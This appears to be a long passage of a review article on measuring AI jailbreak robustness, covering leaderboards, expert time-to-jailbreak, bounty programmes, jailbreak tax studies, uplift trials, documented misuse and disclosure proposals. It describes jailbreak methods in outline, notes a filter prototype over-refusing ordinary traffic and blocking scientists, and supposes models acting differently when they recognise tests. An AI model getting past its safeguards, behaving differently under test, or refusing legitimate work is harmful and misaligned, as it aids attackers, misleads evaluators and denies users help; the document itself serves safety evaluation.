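FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. The first version left out open-weight models because the team hadn't settled on a fair standard for them, although Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published one of these tests separately in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a single reusable attack. Tested only with direct requests, it would have looked about as safe as the models at the top of the leaderboard.

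Other testers have found similar differences between developers. In Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), which covers other harms, including self-harm, attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% against Google's Gemini. In Gray Swan's tests of newer models, Google also did worse than OpenAI on chemical weapons. FAR.AI had found Google's earlier model much stronger in biology than in chemistry, but in Gray Swan's tests Gemini 4 Neon broke slightly more often in biology (6.2% of attempts) than in chemistry. The two organisations used different attacks and measures, so the change may be due to the tests rather than the models.

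FAR.AI sent the four developers an unredacted copy before publication and asked for factual corrections, but the public version doesn't include their replies. Gleave said developers react very differently to the same kind of finding. One treated a serious universal jailbreak as its highest priority, while another answered that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe reporting channels that differ from company to company and confidentiality agreements that keep findings from the public.

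They also mention that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. This gives its staff experience that few outsiders have, but it could bias the leaderboard. A developer that has received FAR.AI's findings can fix the weaknesses FAR.AI knows how to look for, and its next model would then do better on FAR.AI's test than on someone else's.

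## Expert red-teaming and the hours it takes

A skilled red-teamer learns from each response. A refusal by the model, a block by a filter and a vague answer each call for a different next step, and the attack that works may be one devised during the test. FAR.AI's expert could draw on experience but had to decide on every attack in advance. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

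Testers often report how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, because a success rate describes expert red-teaming poorly. A tester might send 300 failed messages while working out how a filter behaves, and then find a technique that gets nearly every request answered. Reporting that as one success in 301 would be misleading.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute. By then the Institute had studied more than 30 leading AI systems and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. It measures how long its experts take to find an attack that reliably makes a model answer requests for forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

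For requests about biological misuse, the time to jailbreak rose from 10 minutes on one system to over 7 hours on another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gave further comparisons in a talk the same month. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) calls the time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" that the team hopes to improve on.

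| What the comparison varies | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse) | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Kind of request, on one model | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 10 minutes (other harms) |
| Developer, among recent models | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

Davies also reported much less progress on open-weight models. According to a summary published with the talk, these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but Davies didn't give that figure in the talk.

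The team took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the older system, but had to invent an attack for the newer one. A developer could produce much of this 40-fold increase in time just by blocking every published attack, which would force experts to start from scratch. This would make attacks harder, but it wouldn't mean the underlying weakness had become 40 times rarer.

The comparison also rests on one search per system. Suppose that a team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so the chance of finding none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If two systems were equally hard to break, the chance that the second search would take at least $r$ times as long as the first would be

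$$\Pr(T_2 \ge rT_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r T_1}\big] = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes, which gives a probability of $1/43$, or about 2.3%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real searches are probably less random, because testers build on what they have learned, and that would narrow the interval. The Institute also picked this pair to illustrate progress, and stresses that other systems improved much less.

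### Capability and resistance

The Institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognise an attack and refuse. Using data from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies described the trend as positive but small beside the 40-fold change, and credited most of the improvement to developers' spending on safeguards.

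This seems to conflict with the capability-gap study, in which attacks by language models failed much more often once the target was more capable than the attacker. But the contest measured success rates rather than hours, and it compared models from developers with very different safeguards, which could easily hide a moderate effect of capability.

The Institute has not published how much each developer spent, so its explanation is partly a judgement from working with them. Comparing different kinds of request on a single model gives better evidence. The model is equally capable in both cases, but finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 times as long. Dedicated safeguards are the obvious reason, although biological misuse may also be easier to guard against.

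### Results from 2026

In spring 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

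The next model did no better in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the safety document released with the model, describes several rounds in which the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

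OpenAI had already searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips or their equivalent. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cyber benchmark, and on none after OpenAI added protections. The Institute's successes suggest that the automated search had missed many weaknesses.

Someone who saw only FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol might have expected the Institute's experts to need far longer than a few hours, even with their advantages. The experts could adapt their attacks, had inside information, and worked on versions that OpenAI was still repairing.

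The results for OpenAI's next major model look better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. OpenAI's own adaptive attackers also did worse against Astra than against earlier models. Four private organisations had also tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to fix what they found, so the Astra results are some evidence of progress.

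Part of the change could come from the criteria. For GPT-5.6, an attack counted as universal at the first stage if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI required the attack to unlock behaviour that the safeguards should block, then checked how much of the model's ability remained. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that helped with developing software exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. OpenAI doesn't state in the card how many hours the private testers spent, or mention any test by the Institute in the section on jailbreaks, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts who broke GPT-5.6 in hours would now need days.

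### Paying strangers to break a filter

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, so it can draw on many more people than a government team can. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran through the security company HackerOne. The target was a Claude model behind two filters, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic had trained both filters on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

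The team invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants had to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a model without safety training. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. They could earn up to \$15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered.

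Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a participant survey that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The testers submitted 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

Whether this counts as a clean result depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. If it only had to get answers to most of the questions, those nine reports would qualify. But many of the best reports exploited the grading, by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. One report appeared to get answers to every question, but the team traced this to a fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma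 and colleagues don't count this against the filters, though the fault would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, so it was too strict to release. In February 2025, Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions, and nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants succeeded in the last two days. One of them used a technique that Anthropic accepted as universal, and another used a technique it considered borderline. The four shared \$55,000.

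Two conditions of the test helped the attackers. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have had to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

### Counting jailbreaks per query

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later versions of the system, with top payments of \$25,000 to \$35,000. The last-generation version has separate filters for requests and answers. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes coded language easier to spot. The two-stage version screens everything with a filter that takes little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The production version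 first screens exchanges with a program that reads the model's internal states and takes very little compute.

Because the versions received different amounts of testing, the researchers mainly compare them by "high-risk vulnerabilities" per query. These are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal attack gets it to answer all eight.

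| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per million queries | Universal attacks | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

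Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four, but there were too few high-risk attacks to establish that. If it were as easy to break as the last-generation version, and the 14 high-risk attacks on the two had fallen at random among their combined queries, there would still be about a 15% chance of one or none landing on the production version. There is stronger evidence that the three newer versions as a group are more robust than the last-generation version, with eight attacks in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000. Chance would produce a gap that large in their favour only about 5% of the time. The questions, rewards and underlying models also changed during the bounty.

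The hours are even harder to interpret. The paper notes that the production version took the longest to yield a *first* high-risk attack, at 30 hours. But it had only one such attack, and the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time even if the two systems are equally strong.

The production version's clearest improvement over the 2025 prototype is that it disrupts ordinary users far less. It flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, a tiny fraction of the share the prototype refused. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at about one per 580 hours. The limit for the prototype was about one per 1,570 hours, so the production version's clean result is weaker evidence than the prototype's, though it applies to a system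 people can actually use.

### What the hours leave out

An hour of red-teaming by one person isn't equivalent to an hour by another. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded that there were none.

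Total hours can also be misleading when they are split among many people. The 183 active participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, while successful attacks in the later bounties typically took around 30 hours, and one took 100. Many of the first group may have stopped before they knew the system well enough to break it, and their combined hours don't produce the understanding that one person gains from several hundred. The pay may not have encouraged persistence either, since Anthropic paid out \$95,000 in total, or about \$20 per estimated hour. OpenAI has since opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 to researchers it invites or selects, according to *GPT 5.5* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

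Inside information about a model's safeguards can considerably shorten the search for a jailbreak. For the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI gave the Institute the exact wording of its policies, live verdicts from its classifiers, and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. A criminal would have none of this and would normally need longer. OpenAI also prefers red-teamers who have worked on several of its launches because they don't have to start from scratch. The time they report for a new model therefore doesn't include the time they spent learning on earlier ones.

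A count of expert hours also excludes automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one system refused a request, Davies's team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* says that in February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool might take months to build and then reduce the human work on the next system to almost nothing. The recorded expert hours would then fall even if the safeguards had improved.

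Outsiders can't correct for most of this, because the Institute doesn't name the systems in its comparisons or publish the attacks. It has good reasons for secrecy, but nobody else can repeat the 7-hour test with different experts.

The hours measure how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, which only one person has to do. Once someone shares it, the next attacker may need only minutes, as the Institute did with the older system, unless the developer learns of the jailbreak and blocks it first.

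### Why the measure is still useful

Even when experts can break every system, the time they need helps distinguish good safeguards from poor ones. Timing their attacks also directly tests what developers say they are trying to achieve. OpenAI, for example, accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

The measure works best when the same team compares systems under the same conditions, because skill, tools and access then affect both times and much of their influence cancels out of the ratio. Davies's comparison of 5 hours with 10 minutes on a single model therefore deserves more confidence than either number alone. Differences this large are also useful without being precise. If a team can jailbreak a model in 10 minutes outside biology, the developer knows where to work next, whether the true ratio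 is 10 or 100.

Longer searches also give a developer more time to notice the attacker and intervene, although an attacker could spread the work across many accounts.

Testers could make the measure much more informative without revealing any attacks. They could have several experts work on each system separately and publish everyone's hours, including those of people who gave up, along with the access and automated tools each person had. Anthropic already asks bounty participants to report how long their attacks took to develop. If testers also published the hours of those who failed, readers could estimate the chance that an expert breaks a system within a day or a week, and how much that chance varies between experts.

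## From a successful jailbreak to real-world harm

Expert red-teamers can often get a forbidden answer within hours, but the answer causes harm only under further conditions, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. The answer must be correct and let the attacker do something they couldn't do before. The attacker must then act on it before the developer stops them.

| Step towards harm | What can measure it | Main weakness of the measure |
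|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Questions with known answers, asked with and without a jailbreak | The questions have to be harmless |
| The answer adds to what the person could already do | Trials that compare people with and without a model | Trials are slow, so the models are old by publication |
| Nobody stops the attacker | Developers' records of bans and investigations | The records include only attackers who got caught |
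| The attacker acts on the answer | Investigations of real attacks | They rarely show whether the attacker needed a jailbreak |

### Whether a jailbroken answer is correct

Few researchers can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the ETH Zurich experiment that Gleave described, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The team instructed some Llama 3.1 models never to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safeguards and reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking. They also tested a matching set about unicorns and potions to see how odd but harmless wording affected the model's answers.

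The team then applied eight jailbreaks. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy without the added refusals and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, then

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack in which a second model rewrites the request reduced that accuracy by up to 91% in relative terms, leaving about 8% of its answers correct. The largest loss in the study was 92%. An attack that shows the model many examples of answered requests caused almost no loss, and jailbreaks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%. The 405B Llama model lost about as much as the smaller ones, so greater capability didn't seem to help.

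Some of the loss may have come from the rewriting itself. The researchers told the attacking model not to change the question, but if it altered a number anyway, the target model was solving a different problem.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different conclusion about stronger models. The team, from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and most came from experienced red-teamers. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result.

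On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7% (7.1 points). A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at that setting outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and codes, so they didn't test the attacks that did the most damage in the ETH Zurich study, in which another model rewrites each request. Much of the improvement in their stronger models came from better decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. None of the eight ETH Zurich attacks relied on a code, so the larger Llama models couldn't benefit from better decoding.

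The 7.7% figure also makes the attacker's position look slightly better than it is, because someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which of ten ways of asking works best. The extra reasoning accounts for part of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, although an attacker could choose that setting too.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The important exception is an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published earlier in 2026. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on three Claude models, and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to assume that a jailbreak will make its answers much worse.

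Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, they cut performance by an average of 40%. Small losses at each step can add up to a drop this large. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each step by 5%, the chance of finishing falls by $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. The team didn't test this explanation, and a model that checks its own work could recover from some mistakes.

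### Whether the answer adds anything

A correct answer makes little difference if the attacker could have found it in a library or can't use it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a trial of what novices could do with help from such models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and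 a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but that difference could also be due to chance (P = 0.059). The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

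The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial tests how useful the answers were separately from how hard they were to get. A novice who also had to find a jailbreak would presumably have done no better.

The trial doesn't show how much later models would help. For most of it, the best models available were o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models have improved greatly since. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. Many participants also used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested only novices, and someone with some training might gain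 more from the same answers.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology work that needs no laboratory. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

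In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure isn't a count of jailbreaks, because the safeguards may not have been meant to block many of the questions, and some participants had experience testing models. But it suggests people can get a lot of useful help without a jailbreak.

Estimates of how laboratory skill affects the risk of an actual outbreak rely on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This estimate deserves caution because experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core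 tasks in the original trial, far more than actually did.

### Whether the developer stops the attacker

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of the accounts it banned in that period.

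Monitoring hinders someone searching for a jailbreak much more than someone using one. Suppose each harmful request has a 0.5% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who has a jailbreak and needs ten requests has a 95% chance of finishing, while one who needs 1,000 requests to find a jailbreak has a chance of $0.995^{1000} \approx 0.7\%$. The searcher can reduce this risk by spreading the requests over many accounts. With 100 accounts making ten requests each, the developer would ban only about five, unless it noticed that they belonged to the same person.

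Attackers can hide behind someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets before Anthropic stopped the campaign. In another case, Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation only after outside investigators tipped it off.

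Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for the developer to ban. For closed models, a developer could test its monitoring by having red-teamers run realistic campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who look for misuse. It could then publish how far the red-teamers got.

### Documented misuse and the role of jailbreaks

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Other cases appear in press accounts, including Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026), Ahmed's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (2026) and Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

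| Case | Source | Evidence of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Anthropic | None described |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Anthropic | None described |
| Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and looked for unknown flaws in security products | Anthropic | None described |
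| Hacktivist campaign against European political parties and media | Anthropic | None described |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Rewording, but no clear jailbreak |
| Commercial attack tool that a Russian-speaking hacker built on Claude | Mascellino | Reported |
| Amateur hacker who breached 14 companies | Ahmed | Not established |
| Hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons | Constantin | Not established |

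In the influence operation, Claude objected to political bias in a scheme for scoring staff, and the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. Claude also refused a more serious request, to name real people as militants, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to use jailbreaks to get help with weapons and attack planning, but they don't link any particular attack to a jailbreak.

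Anthropic's published cases don't show that jailbreaks hardly matter, because the company picks out the most notable ones and may leave out techniques that others could copy. But hackers often ask for the same help as professional security testers, so a model may help them without a jailbreak. A stress test built only from goals that models refuse when asked outright would miss this kind of misuse.

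### Why the weakest suitable model matters

Stress tests usually score one model at a time, but an attacker can choose among all of them. If $c_m$ is the cost of breaking model $m$, the cost of getting help with a task $t$ is

$$\text{cost}(t) = \min\{\,c_m : m \text{ can do task } t\,\}.$$

FAR.AI roughly estimates that a universal jailbreak costs \$58 for Grok 4.5 and over \$14,200 for Claude Fable 5. If both models can do the task, an attacker can pay the \$58, and doubling the cost of breaking Fable 5 would not raise that price. Fable 5's safeguards therefore make a difference only for tasks that no cheaper-to-break model can do. There will be fewer of those tasks as less protected models improve. This trend is especially hard to prevent with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI broke almost completely with one reusable attack.

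Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers might also combine help from several models to get around the safeguards on each one. A strong model might answer only questions that look harmless on their own, while a weaker model with poor safeguards handles the rest. No single exchange would then have to count as a successful jailbreak. Some attackers already use more than one model. For example, the hacktivist in Anthropic's report used software agents to check findings from different AI models.

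None of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. This is consistent with attackers choosing models with weaker safeguards. But Fable 5 had been out for only a few months, so the attackers may have kept using models they already knew.

An attacker who switches to a weaker model gets answers that are less accurate to begin with, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests the weaker models also lost more of their accuracy when jailbroken. An attacker with a demanding task may therefore still have to jailbreak one of the best models.

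### What changes after the test

A published score describes a system as it was during testing. Developers then change their safeguards, often in response to the test, and the score becomes out of date. For instance, after Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report, any earlier success rate for it was far too high.

A jailbreak that a developer says it has fixed may still work. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's account of reporting two working jailbreaks to Anthropic after a study in July 2026. Anthropic marked them as resolved, but the researcher retried one shortly before the company's stock market listing and found that Claude was still vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. This is one person's account, but developers can easily test for this kind of failure by keeping every reported jailbreak and rerunning them all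 after each update.

New attacks can quickly make a good test result out of date, even if the system doesn't change. The bounty on the production version of Anthropic's filters found no universal jailbreak. A few months later, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack got nearly all of their harmful requests past the deployed filters. The filters may have differed between the two tests, and the second used only 25 requests, so the attack's success doesn't prove that the bounty missed the weakness.

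A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed in real use, but the model recognises half of the attacks in a test as tests and refuses all of those. The test will record a success rate of 5%. The test can also overstate the real success rate if the model treats it as a harmless exercise and answers more freely.

The size of this effect in jailbreak tests is unclear. They may be less affected than tests of a model's general conduct, because a tester can send exactly the text that a criminal would send. Well-known public requests, such as HarmBench's, are probably the easiest to recognise. Testers could look for the effect by rewriting requests to resemble ordinary traffic, keeping the same goals, and comparing the success rates.

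### Reporting what outsiders find

People outside the companies find many jailbreaks after release, but they often have no good way to report them. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their proposal in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction, under confidentiality agreements that still applied after the jailbreak was fixed. Anthropic also had a more open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

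The proposal asks developers for four changes:

- confidentiality agreements that let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected developers about it
- public criteria for what counts as a severe jailbreak
- reporting programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm
- regular sharing of jailbreak data and fixes between developers

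Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports and grade them all by the same criteria. It would notify every affected developer, give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication, and pay the researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave borrow this idea from software security, where the CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role since 1988.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers find in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. The fix times would be especially useful because success rates and expert hours measure only how hard a model is to break, and the harm also depends on how long a known weakness stays open.

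Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than software flaws because a developer may block one version of a jailbreak and leave the general technique working. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if they are right, a waiting period does little for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

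A clearinghouse also needs developers to cooperate. The researcher in the iGuRu.gr article had worked with staff at the institute that runs CERT, but says Anthropic didn't reply to messages about the unfixed jailbreak.

### A common standard for safeguards

Even with better reporting, developers could still test and describe their safeguards in different ways. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each kind of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do, so readers could see the jailbreak tax alongside the success rate.

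GovAI wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the model's safeguards may differ by platform or customer. Requirements would become stricter as models became more helpful for biological misuse, and developers would explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings.

The last two recommendations concern legitimate science. Vetted researchers would get access with fewer restrictions, and developers would monitor that access more closely in return. Constantin reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, but that Claude blocked scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter filters alone might stop more requests like those from Cisco, but they would probably also block more legitimate scientists.

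GovAI accepts that its recommendations don't cover everything. Current evaluations focus on the model's own safeguards and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore sketches a wider framework that would combine results for all these layers of protection into "safeguard levels", to indicate whether a system is protected well enough against a particular kind of attacker.

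A single level would be easier for a regulator to use than a dozen separate scores, but combining the layers' scores fairly is difficult. An average could hide weak monitoring behind strong filters. Using the weakest layer's score would be too harsh, because one layer can catch what another misses. Multiplying the failure rates would work only if the layers failed independently, but a stolen account or a well-disguised request might get past several at once.
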